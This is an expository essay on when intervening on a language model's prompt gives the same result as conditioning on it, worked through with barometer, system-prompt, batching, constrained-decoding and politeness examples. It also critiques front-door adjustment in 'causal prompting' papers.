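# Causal and correlational explanations of language-model behaviour: when intervening on the prompt equals conditioning on it

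## Language models, prompts and causal claims

A language model is a program that receives a prompt and produces a reply by continuing the text. People who want to know why it gave a particular reply usually look in the prompt. They might say that the model refused because the request mentioned a weapon, or that it suggested a cheaper treatment because the notes described the patient as a woman. Such an explanation can be correlational, meaning that outputs like this tend to follow prompts like that. It can also make the stronger, causal claim that the output would have been less likely if the prompt had lacked that detail.

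Suppose a company's logs show that its model refuses 30 per cent of the requests that mention a weapon and 2 per cent of the rest. Mentioning a weapon may cause the refusals. Or people who mention weapons may also be more likely to ask how to hurt someone, and the model would refuse those requests even without the mention. The percentages are consistent with both explanations. To distinguish them, one has to remove the mention of the weapon, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged and run the model again many times, because the same prompt can produce different replies.

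### How a model turns a prompt into text

"Prompt" here means all the text that a model receives before it writes, including the user's latest question, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), any documents the software has retrieved, and the earlier turns of the conversation. A chat model can use earlier messages mainly because the software resends the whole conversation with each new one.

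A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own integer. From the sequence of integers, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the sequence. The network then runs again on the longer sequence, and the process repeats until the routine draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

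The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. For a prompt x and a reply y made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the last of them the end marker,

P(y | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the prompt is "What is your favourite colour?", the reply begins with the token "Blue" with probability 0.8, and the end marker follows "Blue" with probability 0.5. Then the probability that the model replies with only "Blue" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The probability that it begins with "Blue" and continues is also 0.4.

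A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. The network produces a raw score for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each temperature-1 probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results to sum to one. If the only candidates are "Blue" and "Green", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the routine always takes the most probable token, so the reply becomes a function of the prompt. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, cautions that this holds "at least approximately".

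A language model computes the distribution over the next token deterministically from the preceding tokens, so chance enters only when a token is drawn from that distribution. Even the draw is not truly random, since ordinary computers use pseudo-random number generators, which are deterministic procedures whose output looks random. For most purposes this makes no difference, because a decent generator will still pick a token with probability 0.01 about 10,000 times in a million draws. It matters when someone asks what one particular run would have produced under another prompt.

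Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its computations. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, the model assigns a distribution P(y | x) to every prompt x short enough to fit in its input. Beckers describes a language model as "a family of conditional probability distributions", one for each prompt. He treats changing the temperature as, in effect, changing the model, because it changes the whole family. In what follows, a "fixed model" is one whose weights and sampling settings stay the same.

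The family includes distributions for prompts that nobody has ever typed, but it does not include P(x), the frequency of each prompt x. That frequency depends on the users and the software around the model, so two companies that run the same model can have quite different prompts in their logs.

### Reading the dial and moving the needle

A barometer reading and a storm are the standard example of two things that correlate although neither causes the other. A storm often follows a drop in the reading, so a low reading is a good reason to expect bad weather. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't cause a storm. A fall in atmospheric pressure both lowers the reading and brings on the storm. Pressure is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* traces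 the example to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1969.

A causal graph puts this into a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects:

reading ← pressure → storm

Leaving out an arrow from the reading to the storm is as much a causal claim as drawing the other two. The reading and the storm are still connected through pressure, by following the arrow into the reading backwards to pressure and then the arrow from pressure to the storm. This is a back-door path, which is a route between a supposed cause and its supposed effect that has an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. A back-door path can produce a correlation, but none of that correlation is due to the supposed cause.

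The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two situations. P(storm | reading is low) is the proportion of days with a storm among those on which the needle happened to be low. This is conditioning, which restricts attention to the cases in which a variable has a given value. P(storm | do(reading is low)) is the proportion of days that would have a storm if somebody set the needle low, whatever the pressure. This is intervention, which corresponds to deleting every arrow in the graph that points into the variable and leaving the others unchanged.

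A numerical example shows the difference. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through a case with the same causal structure, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman eat bananas and also gives her migraines. The same figures can be used for the weather. Suppose the pressure is low on 20 days in 100. On those days, a low needle reading and a storm each have probability 0.9; on all other days, each has probability 0.1. Given the pressure, the reading and the storm are independent.

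In 100 days, the needle will then be low on 18 of the low-pressure days and 8 of the others, or 26 days in total. About 17 of those days will have storms (0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 8), so the probability of a storm given a low reading is about 0.65. About 9 of the remaining 74 days will have storms, a probability of 0.12, so the barometer forecasts storms very well.

Now let somebody fix the needle. The joint probability of all three variables was

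P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure),

and the intervention strikes out the middle factor, because pressure no longer has any say in where the needle stands. The other two factors survive unchanged. The probability of a storm is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 with the needle held low, and it is 0.26 with the needle held high. *Seeing* a low needle raises the probability that the pressure is low from 20 to 69 per cent, and the forecast rises with it. Putting the needle there leaves that probability at 20.

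A person can set a variable by hand without intervening on it in the causal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the atmospheric pressure and sets a barometer's dial to match. Even if the experimenter chooses freely, the dial still predicts storms, because the pressure still determines the dial's setting through the experimenter. Setting the dial with a randomizing device would break that link. Setting a cause can also affect the outcome by another route. For example, patients who take a useless drug may recover because being treated helped them, even though the drug itself did nothing. A proper intervention changes the outcome, if at all, only through the variable it sets.

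Experiments are not always possible, and a good part of causal inference consists of ways to get by without them. The commonest is adjustment, which means comparing cases that are alike in the confounders and then averaging over the confounders' overall distribution. With x for the supposed cause, y for the effect and z for the confounders,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over all values of z.

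In the weather records, storms follow 90 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of other days, whether the needle is low or high. Weighting these two figures by the shares of low-pressure and other days among all days, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 0.26 for either reading. This matches the experiment's result without anyone having to touch the barometer. Plain conditioning on a low needle averages the same two figures and goes wrong only in its weights, because it uses the share of low-pressure days among *low-needle* days, 69 per cent, instead of their share among all days.

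The formula works only if z is chosen well. The back-door criterion, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that no variable in z be an effect of x and that the variables together block every back-door path. Adjusting for a variable on a path normally blocks that path. The exception is a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head. It blocks the path unless one adjusts for it or one of its effects, and adjusting for it can create a correlation that was not there before. It is therefore a bad idea to adjust for every recorded variable. Choosing z requires a view of which way the arrows run, which the records alone seldom supply.

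Adjustment also requires positivity, which means that every value under comparison must occur with non-zero probability among otherwise similar cases. In Jeffrey's version of the barometer story, the mercury falls *whenever* the pressure drops below a certain level. The records therefore contain no low-pressure day with a high reading, and we cannot use them to estimate how often storms occur on such days, because the calculation would divide by zero. When positivity fails, more data from the same source will not help, but an experimenter can produce the missing case by keeping the reading high while the pressure falls.

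### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches these levels with seeing, doing and imagining, and supplies the medical questions in the table below.

| Level | A medical question | A question about a language model |
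|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? | Does the model refuse more often when the prompt mentions a weapon? |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | If we delete the weapon from these prompts, will the model refuse less often? |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | The model refused this request this morning. Would it have answered, on that occasion, had the weapon not been there? |

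The barometer example illustrates the step from association to intervention. The step from intervention to counterfactual is easier to miss, because both kinds of question concern a change. Intervention questions are about how outcomes would be distributed over many cases or runs, while counterfactual questions are about how a particular case that has already happened would have turned out if something had been different.

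The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how far apart the answers can be. Among people like Ted, 11 per cent develop lung cancer if they have been exposed to asbestos and 6 per cent if they have not, and nothing confounds the comparison. Ted was exposed and has lung cancer. If everyone who would get cancer without exposure would also get it with exposure, then 6 of every 11 exposed patients would have got cancer anyway, and the probability that Ted would have escaped it without the asbestos is 5/11, or about 0.45. But the 6 per cent could be entirely different people, whom asbestos would protect. Then exposure caused all 11 cancers, and the probability is 1. A perfect experiment on any number of people would yield the same 11 and 6 per cent in both cases.

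The example reflects a general result. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all causal systems, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level leave questions at higher levels undetermined. Answering those questions from lower-level data also requires assumptions, such as a causal graph that one has reason to believe.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that studies of language models' internals often describe associations as if they were findings about interventions or counterfactuals. Their running example is refusal. If a researcher can predict a refusal from a model's internal state, this shows only that the state carries information about refusal. The state may not cause the refusal, since something earlier in the computation might cause both, as a fall in air pressure both moves a barometer's needle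 and brings a storm. Overwriting the state and seeing refusals change is better evidence that the state causes them, but only under the conditions tested.

"Almost all" leaves room for exceptions, and a language model may be one. Beckers argues that the three levels give the same distribution when the variable is the whole prompt and the sampling is treated as truly random. If he is right, conditioning on the whole prompt gives the same probabilities as intervening on it. But people who ask why a model wrote something usually have a narrower variable in mind, such as the politeness of a request, one line in a patient's notes, or a step in the model's own reasoning. Any of these may share a cause with the output, so we need to know for which variables changing the input tells us the same as observing it.

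## Why intervening on the whole prompt equals conditioning on it

Suppose the variable is the whole prompt. A user's reasons for writing a prompt can affect the model's reply only through the text. So the replies that followed a given prompt in the logs should have the same distribution as the replies we would get by sending that prompt ourselves. A short derivation confirms this and shows which assumptions it depends on.

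### The derivation

We can write the output as Y = f(X, N), where X is the prompt and N is everything else that can differ from one run to the next. For a fixed model, N consists mainly of the pseudo-random numbers used in sampling. The function f is the program, which always produces the same text from the same prompt and the same numbers.

In the simplest case, the reply is a single token and N is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When the prompt is a question about the model's favourite colour, the model replies "Blue" if N is below 0.8 and "Green" otherwise.

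To intervene, we put in the prompt x, whatever the user would have typed, and leave N alone:

P(y | do(x)) = P(f(x, N) = y).

To condition, we look only at the occasions on which the prompt happened to be x:

P(y | x) = P(f(X, N) = y | X = x) = P(f(x, N) = y | X = x).

The two expressions differ only in the final "given X = x". If N is independent of X, learning that the prompt was x doesn't change the distribution of N, so we can drop that condition and the two probabilities are equal. In the colour example, N falls below 0.8 on 80 per cent of all occasions, and also on 80 per cent of the occasions when somebody asks about colours.

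The equality can fail when the prompt depends on N. If a user could see N before typing and asked about colours only when it was above 0.8, the logs would contain only "Green", although anyone else who asked would get "Blue" four times out of five.

Nothing here requires the prompts themselves to be random or uncaused. The causal graph is

user's situation → prompt → reply ← sampling noise

and the user's situation can include anger, a deadline or a plan to hurt someone. It affects the reply only by way of the prompt. Atmospheric pressure, by contrast, has an arrow to the storm that bypasses the barometer's needle. Beckers leaves the user out and treats the prompt as a root variable, one with no arrows into it, so that an intervention has no arrows to delete. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes what remains of an intervention on such a variable: we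 give the chosen value probability 1 and leave the rest of the model as it was.

The same result follows from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The second rule gives the condition for replacing do(x) with x. We first delete every arrow that leaves X. This removes any effect of X, so any open path that still connects X and Y must carry another kind of correlation. If there is no such path, then P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). If adjusting for some variable w blocks the remaining paths, then we can make the replacement among cases with the same w, so P(y | do(x), w) = P(y | x, w).

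For the prompt, we delete the arrow from prompt to reply. The user's situation still points to the prompt and the noise still points to the reply, but no path connects the prompt to the reply, so intervening on the prompt equals conditioning on it. In the weather graph, the needle has no outgoing arrows to delete, and the path through pressure still connects it to the weather. Intervening on the needle therefore equals conditioning on it only among days with the same pressure.

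### What has to be true for N to be independent of X

In practice, independence means that X is the complete input, the weights stay fixed, the sampling noise is unrelated to who is asking, and nobody chose which records to keep by looking at the output.

Analysts are most likely to violate the condition that the prompt be the complete input, because logs often contain only what the user typed. Suppose half of a service's sessions run under a hidden system prompt that tells the model to be cautious. The model refuses message x with probability 0.8 with the system prompt and 0.2 without it. The operator uses the system prompt in a product whose customers send x especially often, so 90 per cent of the logged uses of x have it.

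Suppose 500 of 1,000 sessions have the system prompt, and the user message x appears in 90 of those and in 10 of the others. The model refuses 72 of the 90 and 2 of the 10. An analyst who sees only the users' messages finds 74 refusals in 100, so P(refusal | x) = 0.74. Now suppose someone sends x in all 1,000 sessions, whatever the users would have typed. At the same rates, the model refuses in 400 of the sessions with the system prompt and 100 of those without it, so P(refusal | do(x)) = 0.50.

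| | Share with the system prompt | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on x | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 |
| Intervening to send x | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 |

The system prompt is part of N here, and N isn't independent of X, because the choice of product affects both the system prompt and users' messages. Recording the system prompt and counting it as part of X restores the equality. Each of the two full prompts then has its own refusal rate, 0.8 or 0.2, which is the same in the logs and the experiment. The analyst can also recover the 0.50 by adjustment, weighting each rate by its system prompt's share of all sessions.

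Even the 0.50 depends on both the model and how often this operator uses the system prompt. A researcher who sends x to the bare model will find a refusal rate of 0.2. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and people who compare them without noticing this may conclude that the model is inconsistent. Retrieved documents, earlier turns and a date that the software inserts can cause the same confusion.

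Changing the weights has much the same effect as changing a hidden system prompt. If a company updates its model in June and a question becomes popular only in July, the logs for that question come from the new model, while the logs for older questions come mostly from the old one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and gives them a "system fingerprint" to help track such changes. Analysts who have the fingerprints can limit their comparisons to outputs with the same one.

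Some services choose between several models for each request. If the software sends long prompts to a larger model, the choice is a function of the prompt, so it is part of f. But if it sends paying customers to the larger model, and paying customers ask different questions, the choice of model is a confounder.

The sampling noise should not depend on the prompt when the server picks its own random numbers. But OpenAI lets the caller supply a seed, the number from which a pseudo-random generator starts. If one team always uses the same seed and accounts for most of the uses of x, the logs will show much the same reply to x again and again, whereas fresh seeds would produce the full range of replies.

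Selecting runs by their output can distort the logs even when they record the full prompt and the model version, and the noise is unrelated to the user. Suppose the model refuses x half the time, and a safety team keeps every refusal for review but only one in ten of the other replies. From 100 runs it keeps 50 refusals and 5 other replies, so 91 per cent of the records for x are refusals. The share is too high because the team disproportionately kept runs in which the noise led to a refusal. Logs that keep only the replies users rated, or only the last reply after a user has pressed "regenerate" several times, have the same defect.

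### Other people's requests on the same server

N also includes the other people's requests that a server processes in the same batch as yours to use its hardware efficiently, which few users know about. These requests shouldn't affect yours, but they can change the numbers slightly because computers round as they add. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if we add from the left and to 101 if we add the two small numbers first. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the software may split up and order its additions differently for batches of different sizes, so the rounding for one request can depend on which others share the server. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the result can also depend on whether the server kept its intermediate results for the earlier text in memory or had to recompute them.

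Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which says that nearly all language-model services are nondeterministic, mainly because their load, and hence their batch size, varies. So even at temperature 0, the reply is a function of the prompt only if variation in the server's arithmetic doesn't change the reply.

Batching does not by itself break the equality. The other requests in the batch belong to N, which may contain anything independent of X. If the prompt is unrelated to what other people are sending at that moment, P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are the same average over possible batches. The equality can fail if the prompt and the other requests are connected. For example, students may ask for homework help in the evening, when the server is busy. The time of day then affects both the prompt and the batch, which creates a back-door path, even if a very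 weak one.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much the batch affects next-token probabilities. They drew ten questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and ran each one alongside 1, 3, 7 or 15 others picked at random. They repeated the runs and compared the probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged, so that every comparison used the same preceding text. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly from run to run, and those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The pattern was similar for all four models tested and on both NVIDIA and Huawei hardware.

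The size of this variation also limits the gap between the conditional and the interventional probability. For any one token, both are averages of the same batch-dependent values with different weights, so they can't differ by more than the largest and smallest of those values do. If a token's probability ranges from 0.48 to 0.52 across batches, the gap is at most 0.04, however strongly prompt and load are connected. Over a long reply the differences can build up, because one changed token alters the input for all the later ones. Researchers who can't tolerate this can remove the arrow from batch to reply by performing the sensitive additions in the same way for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this.

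### Prompts that nobody has sent

Textbooks define the conditional probability P(y | x) as the ratio P(x, y) / P(x). If nobody has ever sent the prompt x, both terms are zero and the ratio is undefined. But we can still send x and get a reply, so P(y | x) must come from something other than this ratio.

Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, start with a "causal kernel". For a language model with frozen weights, this is the same as Beckers's family of distributions, one for each prompt. They then add the frequency of each prompt. The overall distribution of observed outputs is the average of the kernel's distributions, weighted by those frequencies. If 10 per cent of prompts ask for political writing and get it with probability 0.95, and the other 90 per cent get it with probability 0.01, then about 10.4 per cent of all outputs will be political.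 A change in what people ask for would change the 10.4 per cent but not the kernel.

P(y | x) can therefore mean either the frequency of y among the logged uses of x or the probability that the model assigns to y given x. Where both exist and the conditions above hold, they agree up to sampling error. The second is the better one to use because it exists for every prompt that fits in the model's input. Logged frequencies are a poor substitute because people rarely send a long prompt twice in exactly the same words, and a single reply is very little evidence about a distribution.

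Positivity is much less of an obstacle here than in the weather records, because we can run the model on any whole prompt that is missing from the data. The model assigns a distribution to every prompt, even a page of random characters, but that doesn't mean the distribution is sensible.

### Huber's broader claim

In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber argues for a thesis that sounds like the result above but is much more general, that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities in *every* causal model without loops, including the barometer model. This is possible because the condition includes more than X = x. When we intervene, we learn that X = x has been *made* true, not just that it is true.

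In one version, we condition on x and on c, the direct causes of X, and then average over the distribution c had before the intervention. This is the adjustment formula with c in place of the confounders. For the needle, c is the pressure, and the result is again 0.26. Conditioning on a low reading alone still gives 0.65, so Huber's thesis doesn't make that method any better at predicting the effect of moving the needle.

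For a whole prompt, c is whatever led the user to type it. Once we know the prompt, also knowing c doesn't help us predict the reply, so P(y | x, c) equals P(y | x), and averaging it over c changes nothing. Huber's extra condition therefore makes no difference for a language model.

A related note, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, suggests another way to picture this. Conditioning discards the cases in which X is not x and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Imaging, an idea Huber takes from the philosopher David Lewis, instead moves the probability of each case to the version of that case in which X is x. In a log, conditioning discards every session with a different prompt, while intervening keeps all the sessions and sets the prompt in each to x. If N is independent of X, the discarded sessions have the same mix of noise as the remaining ones, so both operations give the same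 result.

### Text in the middle of a sequence

The equality holds for a prefix, an unbroken stretch of text that starts at the first token. It doesn't generally hold for a later token on its own, even though the same model produces the whole sequence.

Suppose a model begins with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. Token x comes next with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. We can force x into second place by stopping the model after one token and adding x ourselves. A still comes first half the time, because the model has already generated its first token. If instead we let the model run undisturbed and keep only the sequences in which x came second, A comes first more often. The sequence A x has probability 0.45 and B x has probability 0.05, so A comes first in 0.45/0.50, or 90 per cent, of the sequences we keep.

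The difference also affects later tokens. If the third token always repeats the first, it will be A 50 per cent of the time when we force x and 90 per cent when we condition on x.

For three tokens, the product of next-token probabilities is

P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂).

Forcing the second token removes the middle factor, just as fixing the needle removed the factor for the barometer reading. The first token corresponds to the pressure, since it affects both the second token and the third. If we also fix the first token to A, then A x is a prefix, and the third token has the same distribution whether we forced A x or observed it.

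The same distinction matters for constrained decoding, which makes a model's output fit a required format, such as valid code. At each step, the software removes the tokens that would break the format, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and draws from those. If the format allows any first token but requires x as the second, the software draws A or B with equal probability and then must draw x. Half its outputs begin with A, as when we forced x by hand.

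When the model follows the format without being forced to, its outputs begin with A 90 per cent of the time. Users of constrained decoding may mistake the forced outputs for these. To recover the unforced distribution, one can generate freely and discard whatever breaks the format, which is slow if the model rarely follows it. Alternatively, one can weight each forced output by the probability that the model gave to the forced token. Here the weights are 0.9 for A x and 0.1 for B x, which restores the 90 per cent.

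### Is there a confounder between prompt and answer?

Several papers on "causal prompting" assume instead that something confounds the prompt and the answer even for a single model, so that P(answer | prompt) is a biased estimate of P(answer | do(prompt)). In *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the confounder is an unobservable variable U, which represents biases the model picked up from its training text. The paper's graph has arrows from U to both the prompt and the answer.

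Because nobody can record U, they turn to front-door adjustment, a method for unrecorded confounders. It requires a variable that lies between cause and effect. In the textbook example, something unknown may lead people both to smoke and to get cancer. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the unknown factor doesn't affect the tar directly, then we can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and of tar on cancer and combine the two. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, takes the place of the tar. With r for the reasoning and a for the answer, the formula is

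P(a | do(x)) = Σ P(r | x) Σ P(a | r, x′) P(x′),

where the first sum runs over possible reasoning texts and the second over possible prompts x′.

If U stands for the model's biases, it can't confound the prompt and the answer. Training fixes the weights before anyone sends a prompt, and for one model they never change. A constant can't correlate with anything, so it can't make two other things correlate. An arrow from U to the prompt would also mean that the model's biases affect what the user types, but the questions in these experiments come from public test sets. Zhang and colleagues also describe U as a latent concept or implicit reasoning that the model follows when it answers. If the model works out such a concept from the prompt, the arrows run from prompt to concept to answer. The concept is then part of how the prompt affects the answer, and there is no back-door path to block.

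Front-door adjustment can give wrong answers when it is used unnecessarily. It requires the prompt to affect the answer only through the reasoning, but a language model computes its answer from both the prompt and the reasoning. Suppose two yes-or-no questions are equally common and the model writes the same uninformative reasoning for both, but answers "yes" to one with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1. The adjustment formula averages over both questions and gives 0.5 for each. Asking the model each question directly gives the correct probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1.

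Two later papers keep the confounder and extend the method to questions that come with background documents: *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) and *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Both simplify their formulas by treating the question as a constant rather than a random variable. A constant can't share a cause with the answer, so this simplification removes the reason for adjusting. Zhao and colleagues add that the question can't be intervened on directly because it is fixed, so they generate altered versions of the documents instead. But sending a question to a model is an intervention on the prompt, and a very easy one, even though changing the question won't help anyone who wants the original one answered.

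I think U is best read as part of the process that produced the training text.

 

In that text, the topic of a document influenced both how it began and how it continued. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) gives an example with two topics, weather and fairy tales, in which 75 per cent of all documents are about the weather. Among documents that begin "It is a sunny day", only half are about the weather. Forcing every document to begin with that sentence would not have changed the topics, so 75 per cent of the documents would still have continued with the weather.

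For the documents, then, conditioning and intervening differ because the topic is a confounder. For a model trained on them, the opening sentence is the whole prompt. If the model has learned the documents' statistics well, it will continue with the weather about half the time, and this is both its conditional and its interventional probability. No adjustment is needed to find out how this model behaves, even if someone would prefer a different model that continued with the weather 75 per cent of the time. A correlation that was spurious in the training text can become a real cause in the model. If a phrase in the prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer, the phrase is a cause of that answer.

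The method of Zhang and colleagues improves accuracy. It samples 40 chains of thought, sorts them into 8 clusters, and takes a representative chain from each. For each representative, it finds similar worked examples, which show a wrong chain of thought next to a correct one, and has the model improve its reasoning and answer 10 times. A weighted vote over the 80 answers picks the final one. The main comparison is with self-consistency, which samples 40 chains and takes the most common answer. On algebra problems from the MATH test set, accuracy rose from 56.6 to 62.8 per cent for LLaMA 3 and from 58.4 to 70.2 per cent for GPT-3.5.

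Some of the gain may come from the extra computation, although Zhang and colleagues report that their method still does better when both methods use the same amount. The reported scores also use whichever threshold for applying the method worked best for each model and test set. The choice of worked examples seems to matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues chose them at random, LLaMA 3's score on the algebra problems fell to 53.0 per cent, below the score for self-consistency. Yet random choice is arguably closer to the formula, which averages over prompts in proportion to how common they are, not how helpful.

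Accuracy doesn't show whether the method has estimated a causal effect. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95 per cent of the time, the probability of that answer under do(question) is 0.95, and a good estimate should be close to that. The vote shares in self-consistency already estimate this probability, since they come from sending the prompt 40 times and counting the answers. The accuracy gains are evidence that retrieved corrections and a second round of reasoning help models answer correctly, which is useful to know whether or not there is a confounder.

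### Causes in the training data

Training text does help to explain what a model writes, but it does so as a cause of the weights:

training data → weights → reply ← prompt

If a model given the review "tasty burgers, soggy fries" outputs that the customer disliked the burgers, the words "soggy fries" may be a cause of the mistake. We can check by deleting them and running the same model again. Another possible cause is that most reviews in the training data praised everything or complained about everything. To check that, we would have to change the reviews, train another model and give it the same prompt. Both explanations can be true at once, but experiments on the prompt can't test the second because they leave the weights unchanged.

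When we compare several models, their training data vary, so confounding is possible again. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) addresses this in an experiment on how a property of the training dataset affects a model's performance on artificial languages. Probabilistic automata, simple machines that move between states and emit symbols at random, generate the datasets. Selecting datasets that happen to have the property would also select for the automata that tend to produce it, so the researchers model an intervention that sets the property while leaving the mix of automata unchanged.

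Suppose half the languages are easy and half are hard, and models score 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.5 on the hard ones. A certain symbol is common in 80 per cent of the datasets from easy languages and 20 per cent of those from hard ones, but has no effect on learning. Models trained on datasets in which the symbol is common score 0.82 on average, and the others score 0.58. If the researchers set how common the symbol is themselves, both groups average 0.70.

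## Features of prompts in logged conversations

Most questions about prompts concern a prompt feature, which is a property that many prompts share. For example, people ask whether politeness gets better answers, or whether role-play leads to harmful ones. Comparing logged replies to prompts with and without a feature can give a badly wrong estimate of its effect, even when the log contains every word the model received and conditioning on a whole prompt equals intervening on it.

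### Polite prompts and easy tasks

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of easy tasks and 50 per cent of hard ones right, whatever the tone of the request. Half the prompts in its log are polite and half are rude. Easy tasks make up 80 per cent of the polite prompts but only 40 per cent of the rude ones, perhaps because people lose their temper over hard problems.

| Tone | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Correct answers in the log |
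|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 |
| Rude | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 |

Success rates in the log differ by 16 percentage points between the two tones, although tone has no effect on success. Difficulty is a confounder, since it affects both the user's tone and the model's chance of success. Adjusting for difficulty removes the gap. Easy tasks make up 60 per cent of all prompts, so the adjusted success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 for either tone.

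The equality for whole prompts still holds here, and it helps to show where the gap comes from. With T for the feature and x for a whole prompt,

P(y | T = t) = Σ P(y | x) P(x | T = t), summed over all prompts x.

The first factor depends only on the model, while the second, the mix of prompts that people write when they are polite or rude, depends only on the users. Another company could run the same model and find no gap if its rude customers bring easy tasks as often as its polite ones do.

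Confounding can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose rudeness helped, so that the model got 95 per cent of easy tasks and 55 per cent of hard ones right when the user was rude. The log would then show 71 per cent correct for rude prompts, below the 82 per cent for polite ones.

Real users don't choose their tone at random either. *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) found that users with the highest reputations on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were less polite than those with the lowest. If experienced people also ask a chatbot harder questions, rude prompts in its log will fail more often even if tone has no effect. Tone may also have an effect of its own. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) reports that polite English prompts got responses that were, on average, 8 to 15 per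 cent higher in quality than those to impolite prompts, but the ranking of tones varied with the language and the model.

### Adjusting for the whole text

The adjustment above used the difficulty of each task, which real logs seldom include. They do include the text, and the task's difficulty, or the user's expertise or mood, can affect the reply only through the text. An analyst who could adjust for the whole text would therefore block every back-door path, which researchers can rarely guarantee in studies of patients or voters.

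Positivity fails when we condition on a prompt's text, because no polite prompt has the same text as a rude one. For example, "Fix this, you idiot" can't be made polite without changing the text. Almost every text in a log occurs only once, but even one that occurred a thousand times would have the same tone each time, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that when a case could never have received the other treatment, it is hard to say what its outcome under that treatment would mean.

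Adjusting for less than the whole text involves a trade-off, which D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) describe for observational studies in general in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Including more background variables makes it less likely that a confounder is missed, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict from those variables. They prove that if every case has a probability of treatment between η and 1 − η, no classifier can guess the treatment from the background variables with an accuracy above 1 − η. So if a program can use those variables to tell polite prompts from rude ones 99 per cent of the time, η is at most 0.01. Some kinds of prompt then almost never occur in one of the two tones, and the estimate relies heavily on the few exceptions.

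### Text as a treatment

Social scientists met this problem in questions such as whether a polite complaint gets a faster answer. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, list two assumptions that such estimates need besides positivity:

- Ignorability: among cases with the same recorded confounders, which ones received the treatment is unrelated to how each would have turned out with or without it.
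- Consistency: the treatment has no hidden versions with different effects, and treating one case doesn't change the outcome of another.

Random assignment guarantees ignorability and positivity but not consistency. "Rude", for example, covers both curt and insulting prompts, and if the model responds differently to the two, the effect of rudeness depends on the proportion of each.

In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) define the treatment as an instruction to the writer, such as "write politely". The writer's other choices, such as topic and length, may correlate with politeness and also affect the outcome. Pryzant and colleagues therefore use the reader's perception of the text, since the reader produces the outcome after reading it. They divide what the reader perceives into tone and everything else, and adjust only for the latter. This requires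 that the text block every back-door path between the perceived tone and the outcome, that readers perceive the tone the writer intended, and that both polite and impolite tones occur whatever the rest of the text conveys.

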